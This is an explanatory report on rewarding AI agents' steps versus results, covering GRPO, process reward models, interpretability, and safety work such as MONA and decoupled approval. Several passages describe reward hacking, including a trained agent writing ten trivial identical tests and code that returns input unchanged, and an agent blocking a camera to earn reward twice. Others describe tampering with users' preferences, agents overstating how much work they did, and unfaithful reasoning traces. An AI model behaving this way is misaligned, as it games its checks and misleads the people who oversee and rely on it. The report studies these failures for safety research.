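# Rewarding an AI agent's steps as well as its results: accuracy, efficiency and interpretability

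## What it means to reward an agent's steps as well as its result

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use it to train language models as agents, which carry out a job over many steps and call tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database. They have to choose whether to score the agent's result, the steps that led to it, or both.

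A score on the result alone doesn't show which steps contributed to it, and an agent can reach a right answer by bad steps. Scoring the steps as well might therefore make agents more accurate, cheaper to train and run, and easier to inspect. Some researchers reply that scoring the result is enough and that step scores mostly add cost. Others object specifically to scoring a model's written reasoning, because the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

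### Policies, trajectories and rewards

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives probabilities for what the model does next, based on everything it has received and written so far. A language model always produces a token next, which is a word or part of one, and a series of tokens forms a sentence of reasoning, a tool call or an answer. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at a task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) represents a tool-using model's trajectory as a sequence that begins with the task, continues through tool calls, the observations the tools return and the model's own text, and ends with the final answer. The model's *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text in which it works through the task before acting or answering.

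An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. In mathematics it is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; in programming it can be the share of tests that the code passes. A *process reward* scores the steps, which may be steps of reasoning or actions such as tool calls. A *hybrid reward* combines the two, most simply as a weighted average:

R = (1 − w) × R_outcome + w × R_process

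The weight w runs from 0 to 1, and w = 0 leaves only the outcome reward. Rewards used in real training often have more terms. Bista's version adds a bonus for readable formatting and subtracts penalties for unsafe plans and for length. Bista advises that the term for the answer should usually dominate.

When no program can check an agent's work, developers train a second model to score it. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns only from whether final answers were right, while a *process reward model* (PRM) learns to score individual steps. The two are easy to confuse because some ORMs, described in Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, output a probability of success at every token. Their training labels still come from the final answer, so an attempt that contains a reasoning error is labelled correct if its answer is right. The labels for a PRM sit at the end of each step and typically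 mark it as wrong, neutral or correct.

Theorists define the terms a little differently. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) describes process supervision as data that include a reward for every step, and outcome supervision as data that include only the sum of those rewards. Under these definitions, both kinds of supervision give the same quantity, but process supervision gives it in more detail. In the hybrid formula above, the rewards for steps and for the result are separate quantities and can disagree, since an attempt may have sound steps and a wrong result.

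Rewarding steps is necessary because of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which steps of a trajectory caused its success or failure. Bista gives the example of a 200-token solution with a wrong final answer. Training has to adjust all 200 tokens using a single number from the end, which carries no information about where the solution went wrong.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

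Most experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, PPO, needs a second network, the value model, to predict the policy's expected reward at each point. That network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops it and compares the policy's attempts with one another.

1. The trainer takes one task and samples a group of G separate attempts from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts for each question; groups of 8 or 16 are common.
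2. A checker or a reward model gives each attempt a reward.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*: how much better it scored than its siblings, in units of the group's spread.
4. Every token of the attempt receives that advantage. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and the tokens of below-average attempts less probable, in proportion.
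5. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching. One limits how much credit the update can gain from moving a token's probability far from its old value, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

The trainer then moves to the next tasks and samples fresh attempts from the updated policy.

The group mean can replace the value model because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the average reward over enough attempts at a task estimates the policy's expected reward on that task. Comparing attempts at the same task also corrects for difficulty, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem but poor on easy arithmetic.

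Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with the division by the standard deviation and right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one task equals the contrast between its right and wrong attempts multiplied by the standard deviation. When k of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, it is 0.5, the maximum, when four succeed and 0.33 when one succeeds. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, it is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. Bay and Yearick put the share of these unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates.

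### Four attempts at one task

Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a task. A and B get the right answer, and C and D do not. A step scorer gives attempts A to D scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, respectively. The table shows each attempt's hybrid total and GRPO advantage at two weights, alongside its advantage from the outcome reward alone.

| Attempt | Outcome | Step score | Advantage, outcome only | Total, w = 0.5 | Advantage, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.8 | Advantage, w = 0.8 |
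|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right answer, good steps) | 1 | 0.9 | +1.00 | 0.95 | +1.40 | 0.92 | +1.44 |
| B (right answer, bad steps) | 1 | 0.2 | +1.00 | 0.60 | +0.34 | 0.36 | −0.39 |
| C (wrong answer, good steps) | 0 | 0.7 | −1.00 | 0.35 | −0.42 | 0.56 | +0.26 |
| D (wrong answer, bad steps) | 0 | 0.1 | −1.00 | 0.05 | −1.32 | 0.08 | −1.31 |

Training on the outcome reward alone encourages A and B equally, although B's steps were poor. At w = 0.5, training still encourages both right answers, but it encourages A about four times as strongly as B and discourages C much less than D, which is what advocates of hybrid rewards want.

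B and C tie at w = 2/3. At higher weights, C, a wrong attempt with good steps, outranks B, a right attempt with bad ones. GRPO starts to discourage B slightly earlier, at about w = 0.65, because B's total falls below the group mean there. If both scores range from 0 to 1, no wrong attempt can outrank a right one at a weight of 0.5 or less. A designer who cares mainly about correct answers will avoid such reversals, but one who needs a procedure followed may accept them.

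However, a small weight w does not limit the influence of the step scores when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. Suppose all four attempts had failed but kept their step scores. The outcome reward alone would give no update. Under the hybrid reward, each total is w times the step score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w. The advantages are +1.27, −0.82, +0.67 and −1.12 whether w is 0.5 or 0.01 (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). The same cancellation happens when every attempt succeeds. So on tasks that the policy always fails or always solves, the step scores determine the whole update. If groups with identical outcomes are as common as Bay and Yearick found, this affects a large part of training. It helps when the step scores are sound, because those tasks would otherwise contribute nothing, and hurts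 when they are not.

In this example, each attempt has a single total that GRPO applies to every token, so a good step inside a bad attempt gets no separate credit. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a process reward model scores every step of every attempt. The trainer normalises those scores against all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If three successive steps have normalised scores of +1, −0.5 and +0.5, their tokens receive advantages of +1, 0 and +0.5. The middle step's advantage is 0 because the good step after it offsets its negative score. *SocialRL* (2026) applies much the same scheme to conversations, with a reward for each turn and a discount on later turns. It also proves that normalising with the group's own mean and standard deviation biases the update by an amount proportional to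 1/G.

"Process reward" can therefore mean either an extra term in the single total reward for an attempt, which changes how attempts rank, or a separate signal for each step, which directly addresses credit assignment.

### Where step scores come from

The most direct source of step labels is people. For PRM800K, the dataset from the founding experiment on step-by-step supervision in mathematics, annotators checked each step of written solutions. Those labels score text, but people also label actions, usually in combination with automatic methods. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes Web-Shepherd, which supervises web navigation with a mix of human oversight and automatic checks, and GUI-Shepherd, which uses annotations from people and a GPT model to train a step scorer for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Human labelling is accurate but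 expensive, and most of the other sources are attempts to avoid it.

One replacement uses the success rate of continuations. To score step five of a solution, researchers give a model the first five steps and have it finish the problem several times, say eight. The step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, though some researchers instead count the step as correct if any attempt succeeds. Doing this at every step is slow, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error. If any continuation from the midpoint succeeds, the error is taken to be in the second half, otherwise in the first, and the search repeats on that half. For a 32-step solution with eight continuations per step checked, this takes about 40 continuations instead of 256.

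Published work applies this method mainly to text. It could also score actions if the environment can be restored to its state after each action, which is simple for a sandboxed program but harder when an email has already been sent. The method also requires the correct final answers, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. A related technique, PRIME, skips the separate labelling stage. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PRIME derives implicit step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's own attempts.

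Step scores can also come from a language model acting as a judge, which reads the attempt and evaluates each step, often after writing a critique. The judge can score text or actions because it receives both as text. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train one for it. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge using step labels derived from verified final answers. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, as it can with any imperfect step score.

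These sources of step labels measure different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared step scorers trained on labels from people, from a judge and from continuations. In the first test, the scorers looked for the first wrong step in a written solution and received a score out of 100 that combines accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. The scorer trained on human labels reached 56.5, against 46.5 with judge labels and 40.1 with continuation labels, even though it had about 264,000 training samples and the other two had 860,000 each. In the second test, the scorers picked the best of eight answers to a problem. The order reversed, with 65.9% right for continuation labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels, but the gaps are small and taking the majority answer did better than all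 three (66.2%).

Zhang and colleagues explain that continuations measure the chance of future success rather than whether the present step is correct, since a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct one. They kept only the samples on which the judge and the continuations agreed about where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, which roughly matched the judge's labels at finding errors.

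Programmed rules score steps without using a model to evaluate them. Zheng and colleagues list systems that check reasoning steps with formal verification tools and others that run code to see whether an intermediate step works. Rules can also score actions, for instance by penalizing each tool call that does not parse. The scores are as reliable as the rules, and they cover only steps that someone can write a rule for.

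The last source is an expert procedure. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, trained an agent to judge whether a gene causes a disease, a task for which the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) has a standard operating procedure. The procedure sorts experimental evidence into six categories. A supervising agent decides which of six specialist sub-agents should read which article. The process reward depends on how well its calls match those implied by the expert curators' records, as measured by the F1 score, which is 1 for an exact match and falls with each missing or surplus call. Lee and colleagues cube the score and rescale it to run from −4 to +4, so an agent that makes four calls, three of them among the four in the reference set, has an F1 of 0.75 but still gets a slightly negative process reward.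 The outcome reward also runs from −4 to +4 and falls by 2 for each grade the final classification is off. The two rewards have equal weight, and GRPO is applied to their total, with eight attempts in each group.

Lee and colleagues' process reward compares an agent's tool calls with a reference set and does not score the content of its reasoning trace. A developer can therefore reward an agent's steps without grading its written reasoning, so the objection to grading reasoning does not apply to every process reward. Training will still change the trace, because GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token the policy wrote, including the reasoning.

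### What "efficient" and "interpretable" can mean

"Efficient" can refer to labels or to the computing power that training takes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls outcome supervision label-efficient because verdicts on final answers are faster to collect and clearer than verdicts on steps. As for computing power, GRPO does without a value model but has to generate a group of attempts for each task. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, a task that the policy solves half the time needs a group of 11 attempts for the update to reach 95% of its full strength, and a task that it solves one time in twenty needs 69. Lee and colleagues reduced the computation by giving the supervising agent correct findings from the expert records during training instead of running the sub-agents.

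The third sense is how many tokens and tool calls the finished agent uses on a job. Penalizing length and training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's successful solutions both act on this directly. A method that improves efficiency in one sense can reduce it in another. Sampling continuations reduces the need for human labels but uses more computing power. Using a process reward model to pick the best of eight answers may raise accuracy, but the agent must then generate eight answers for every job.

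"Interpretable" is defined even less precisely. Jia and colleagues list better interpretability of model decisions among the intuitive advantages of process supervision, and Zheng and colleagues credit PRM800K with more interpretable reasoning, but neither paper specifies which property this is. The word could refer to at least five properties, and an agent can have some of them without the others. An agent whose job is to repair a program that fails a test can illustrate the differences.

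An agent's trace is *legible* if a reader can follow it, which accuracy does not guarantee. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, without first training on worked examples. It developed useful habits such as checking its own work, but Bista notes that its traces were hard to read and mixed languages.

A trace is *free of errors* if every step is correct. *Trace error* is the share of correct final answers that were reached through at least one wrong step. For example, the repair agent would add to trace error if it misdiagnosed the bug but changed the right line by luck and passed the test.

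The trace is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the output. Suppose the agent found the expected test output in a file, wrote code to print it, and then wrote a derivation of the answer. Even if a reader could follow every line of the derivation and find no mistake, it would be unfaithful because the output came from the file.

The trace is *monitorable* if an observer can use it to predict or detect misbehaviour. Even a disorganised, incomplete trace with many errors can be monitorable. For example, if the agent writes that it will print the expected output and skip the repair, a reviewer can catch it.

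Finally, an agent's work is *auditable* if someone can check the record of what it did against a procedure. This requires a log of the agent's actions, but reveals little about the reasoning behind them. Lee and colleagues use "interpretability" in a similar sense. Their system returns a separate finding and rationale for each category of evidence, so a clinician can see what the agent examined in each article and revise the judgement when new studies appear.

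## The case for rewarding both steps and result

The case for scoring steps began with an argument against scoring results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, co-founders of the AI research company Elicit, made it in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay for Ought, the non-profit lab where they previously worked. They placed AI systems on a range. At one end, developers build a system out of subtasks that people understand and supervise each subtask directly. At the other, they train the system as a whole, adjusting every part to improve the score of the final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI to stay near the first end, though they expected most systems to fall in between and would accept small amounts of training on outcomes.

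Many developers now combine step scores with an outcome reward, drawing on four arguments from the earlier case for rewarding steps alone. First, a result reveals little about how the agent reached it. Second, step scores show where an attempt failed. Third, steps that people have judged remain understandable to people. Fourth, judging actions one by one removes the incentive to corrupt the final measurement, though adding an outcome reward partly restores it.

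### What a result leaves out

Outcome rewards reinforce flawed attempts that happen to reach the right answer, which is one reason *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives for scoring agents' steps.

An agent can also skip work without leaving any sign of it in the result. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller said his team had asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. Models answered that they had not done all 100. A reader who saw only the finished analysis would have had little reason to doubt it. Stuhlmüller blames training based only on outputs, but this is an anecdote from someone who sells a competing product, and he was guessing about how other companies train.

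Some tasks have no result to score. Stuhlmüller and Byun name forecasts over several decades, policy decisions and research on AI alignment. People already trust work of this kind because of its method. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller's newer example is a search for any published paper that refutes a claim. If the agent reports that there is none, a reader can tell whether it searched thoroughly only from the record of its searches.

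### The experiment on school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often a 70-billion-parameter language model at DeepMind reached right answers through wrong steps. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. Developers in 2026 use far more capable models and much harder problems, so the differences between training methods matter more than the error rates.

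The outcome-trained model started from a prompt with five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on the ones with the right final answer, and repeated this for up to five rounds. The comparison model learned by imitating the human-written solutions in the dataset. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because the model learns from every step of each solution. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and gave the most common answer.

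The two models were about equally accurate, with final-answer error of 23.5% after outcome training and 22.3% after imitation. Human annotators then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each model for wrong steps. Trace error, the share of these solutions with a wrong step, was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. Outcome training needed one to four tokens of human-supplied labels per problem, compared with hundreds for imitation, but many more of its right answers came from solutions with wrong steps.

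In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12. Because the answer is right, the outcome reward would have reinforced the nonsense along with the arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues picked this example because it was bad, but it shows the kind of error the measure counts.

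Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models, an ORM and a PRM. They initialized the PRM with the ORM's parameters and trained it on 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first step with a major mistake. They used these models to choose among the 96 solutions at test time and, in some runs, to select the solutions that the policy trained on.

| Training | How the model chose among 96 solutions | Trace error | Final-answer error |
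|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers only | Most common answer | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation | Most common answer | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Right final answers only | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

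Training against a reward model gave trace error between 3.4% and 5.5%. For the model that had imitated human solutions, most of the reduction came from choosing among finished solutions, which cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. Further training changed it little. The training signal mattered much more for the model that had not imitated human solutions. When the ORM chose the answer in both cases, replacing the right-or-wrong reward with ORM scores reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

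The run that reached 5.5% trace error used no human step labels, which is evidence against the view that low trace error requires them. The ORM had learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps and with its own outcome labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the ORM to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally and compare. The result therefore partly supports using outcome labels, but it also supports training on a score that tracks the steps, wherever that score comes from.

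The trace-error figures are noisy, so the small differences among the last few rows of the table mean little. The outcome-trained model's trace-error rate is 19.8%, but it falls to 7.9% if a trace counts as wrong only when both annotators said so, and rises to 31.7% if one annotator is enough. The same range for the imitator is 4.8% to 18.0%. The annotators agreed on 87% of traces, but most traces were correct, so chance accounts for much of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.34.

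Sounder steps also made it easier to know when to trust an answer. When the imitator declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The same approach cut the error only threefold for the model trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when the steps are reliable, though they did not test this explanation.

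None of these runs combined step and result rewards in a weighted sum. The closest runs supervised steps first, through imitation, and rewarded results later. The experiment therefore supports hybrid rewards only indirectly, and it shows little gain in accuracy from process supervision itself. Lightman and colleagues later found evidence of such a gain in the experiment that produced PRM800K.

Uesato and colleagues also warned that mathematics is a favourable domain, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other domains, a bad step may improve the measured result, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. Newer evidence from agents supports the warning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judge models that were rewarded only for their final verdict and then tested on finding the first wrong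 step in an attempt. On agent tasks, training raised the average accuracy of three models by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and the gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics. The paper attributes this to agents often failing through a missing action, too little evidence or unproductive exploration, none of which has to involve a clearly invalid step.

This makes separate step labels more valuable for agents, since outcome labels are less likely to teach a model to judge steps as a by-product. It also makes the labels harder to write, because a scorer that marks each step of an attempt has no step to mark when the agent's mistake was failing to run a search.

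### Finding where an attempt failed

Step labels show where an attempt went wrong, which helps with credit assignment. They also often reveal errors that can't be seen in the final answer, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

Advocates apply the same argument to agents that search for information. *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, which introduced the search agent ReasonRAG in 2025, says that training such agents on outcomes alone leads to sparse rewards, inefficient exploration and conflicting updates. Updates can conflict when an agent issues the same good query in two attempts but misreads a document in one of them. Outcome training then encourages the query in the successful attempt and discourages it in the other. Scoring the query separately would reward it both times.

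*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists several ways developers already combine the two rewards. For example, o1-coder pairs a PRM for reasoning steps with the results of test cases, and Reward-SQL adds step scores to a right-or-wrong reward for database queries. The gene-disease agent also combines both kinds of reward.

Other designs restrict when the step scores count. ARBOR, a method for search agents, adds them when the outcome rewards provide no training signal. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on them to drive learning when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. PAPO uses its process reward only to compare correct attempts. In the earlier four-attempt example, PAPO's rule would let the step scores separate A from B, which both had the right answer, but better steps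 could never narrow the gap between C and B.

### Steps that people can follow

Uesato and colleagues argue that process supervision selects for reasoning people can follow, because a person has to understand a step to approve it. They argue that outcome training instead favours whatever strategy scores well, even if nobody can understand it. Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate this with MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its networks appears to model how the game unfolds, but it need not represent anything a person would recognise, because training adjusted all the networks together to predict rewards and be consistent with one another.

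Rewarding steps requires knowing beforehand how to judge them, which limits where the method applies. Engineers can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the power consumption and area of the finished layout, but to score its individual decisions they would need detailed expert knowledge of what makes a layout good.

Adding an outcome reward may also weaken the benefit. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected developers to start with a sensible division of labour, then train every part to improve an overall metric until nobody could interpret the parts separately. Uesato and colleagues' experiment gives only weak evidence of such an effect. When they trained the imitator further on final answers, final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2% and trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, but the rise was not statistically significant.

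The concern here is whether a trace is legible and free of errors. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in its network's activations, and that this matters especially where a model might deceive. A trace error of 3.4% is therefore not a measure of faithfulness. A label that marks a step as correct cannot show that the step determined the answer, although *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) credits process supervision with encouraging "more faithful stepwise reasoning".

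Tool calls are more reliable evidence of what an agent did than its written reasoning. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller distinguished what a model writes about its thinking from the record of what it opened and ran. If the log shows that an agent never read a paper's methods section, its conclusions about the methods have no support, however convincing its written reasoning is. Elicit now has its agent write a workflow in a small programming language, and software then runs that workflow as written. This enforces a procedure without rewarding the agent for following one. Stuhlmüller considers it an open question how much of the solution is checking the process and how much is checking outputs better.

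### Removing the incentive to tamper

An agent *tampers* when it corrupts the mechanism that scores it. Suppose a company trains a personal assistant to maximise its user's satisfaction ratings over several months. The assistant could raise the ratings by doing its job well, or by gradually nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a judge scores each action as it happens, and training uses only that score for that action. The assistant might still influence its user, but an action that did so would earn no extra reward if the user gave higher ratings a month later. Uesato and colleagues prefer this method to penalising tampering, because penalties apply only to tampering that people detect. People may not notice subtle changes in a user's preferences.

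Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had worked out a formal version in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They showed that scoring actions one at a time is not quite enough, because an action might alter its own score. They instead draw two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and training uses only that score.

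For example, suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score given. If the supervisor scores the action the agent carries out, working gets 1 and pressing gets 10, so the agent learns to press. If the supervisor instead scores a separately chosen action, a press adds 10 to that action's score, whichever action it is. Working then gets 11 and pressing gets 10, compared with 1 and 0 when the agent doesn't press. Working scores one point more in both cases, and on average the extra 10 doesn't affect what the policy learns.

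The proof assumes that tampering shifts all scores equally, and the authors acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering do not. It also assumes that the supervisor can judge the long-term value of an action accurately. Within those limits, the theory held in their experiments in a simulated 3D environment, where standard algorithms tampered and the decoupled ones did not.

An ordinary hybrid reward lacks this protection. When GRPO uses one total reward per attempt, an early action that corrupts the final test gets full credit for passing it. Scoring each step separately does not solve the problem if a token's advantage also includes the scores of later steps, as in the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes. An early action can still increase its advantage by causing later judges to give higher scores. Step scores can discourage tampering that the judge recognizes when it happens, but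 the incentive remains for tampering that the judge misses.

### What removing the incentive requires

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the difference at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its own reward plus the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops everything after the first term, which is the myopic part. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. Each action then maximises only

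r_immediate + r_approval

The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current situation and its two current rewards, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence later ones.

In their main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers trained one set of agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards for both.

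The ordinary agents learned to write tests that were easy to pass. One agent, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times using a list already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It received a high measured reward but did badly on tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents received less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests, and on the sorting problem the MONA agent sorted the list.

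So training can keep the outcome reward, provided that it does not credit that reward to earlier actions. In this experiment, training still rewarded code for passing tests but credited none of that reward to the test-writing step.

The way the tests were scored may explain part of the success. In *43*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2025) pointed out to David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, that trivial tests can be perfectly correct, so a myopic agent should have no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also favoured more thorough tests, even though its instructions covered only correctness, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers this preference realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. But it means that MONA only removed the reward for setting up the cheat, and that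 steering the agent towards better tests took a judge with some sense of what a good test looks like.

The approval score must also not depend on what happens after the action. In a loan-decision task, reward hacking returned under MONA when approval depended on how a frozen model finished the task. This rules out the popular method of scoring a step by its continuations, because those scores come from final answers. Developers who want protection from tampering therefore have to use a judge's prediction, a rule or a person, and give up one of the main ways to avoid paying for step labels.

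A MONA agent will also usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, and it cannot easily learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. In theory, MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval scores are perfect, and does at least as well as an expert if the scores reflect that expert's chances of success from each position. Real overseers are less reliable. Filan raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can misjudge how a plan will turn out, and will then reward a bad plan step by step.

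MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected output for each test. The length penalty discouraged this in the experiment. MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will never find, by chance, a multi-step cheat in which every step looks good. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought monitoring was the better choice for the systems of the time and proposed MONA for much more capable ones.

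Developers can also choose a setting between the two extremes by crediting each action with the rewards from a limited number of later steps, called the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. With a longer horizon, the agent more often learned to block the camera with one box so that it could earn the reward twice. But when the approval scores were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A hybrid reward that GRPO applies to whole attempts uses the longest possible horizon, whatever weight it gives to the steps.

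## The case for rewarding only the result

A program can compare a model's answer with the correct one, or run its code against a set of tests, without relying on the judgment of a person or another model. Researchers who favour outcome rewards want training to use such checks wherever they exist. Outcome labels take little work to produce, and Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained model was about as accurate as the one that imitated human solutions. Judges of individual steps make mistakes, and a policy trained against a judge for long enough tends to exploit them. Rewarding the steps that people consider good may also exclude methods that work better.

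An outcome reward can still teach good steps. If a search query makes success more likely, it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training reinforces it on average, even though some failed attempts discourage it. The conflicting updates that worry advocates of step rewards therefore tend to average out. This requires more attempts, and the policy has to succeed at least occasionally.

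### Learning to reason from answers alone

The best-known evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. A program compared the model's mathematical answers with known solutions and ran its code against test cases. R1-Zero could also earn a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags, but not for the content of the reasoning. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO compared them.

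R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer across several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The traces grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although the training did not directly reward either behavior.

DeepSeek deliberately left out worked examples. It suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried, partly because written solutions often omit reflection and checking. The evidence for this is mixed. DeepSeek-R1, the successor whose training started with thousands of examples of human-like reasoning, did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME (79.8%) and worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). But R1 also went through several more stages of training, so the examples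 may not explain either difference.

In another test, DeepSeek isolated the effect of a single change. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded it for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. R1's training therefore did reward one property of the reasoning, in addition to the result.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

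In an appendix on unsuccessful attempts, *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, general reasoning has no obvious unit to score, since a step could be a line of algebra or a whole paragraph. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, DeepSeek argues that using a trained model to reward steps inevitably leads to reward hacking. Retraining that model to counter the hacking takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

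DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It reports this in an appendix as experience, without measurements, and warns that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

Not all of these reasons apply equally to agents. A tool call has a clear beginning and end, so a step is easier to define than in free-form reasoning. Judging a step can still be difficult. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of step labels supports DeepSeek on this point, because even the scorer trained on human labels was far from perfect at finding errors.

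The objection about reward hacking applies to any trained scorer, whether it judges steps or results. For this reason, DeepSeek also avoided trained outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. The objection favors programmed checks over trained scorers, and programmed checks can score steps too.

DeepSeek's success also depended on conditions that many developers cannot meet. Its early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek also had no reliable way to check writing, so for that it relied on supervised examples and kept reinforcement learning short. In R1's final stage, it used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

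### How much data a learner needs

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a learner that sees only total rewards does not need vastly more data than one that sees step labels, even though step labels contain more information.

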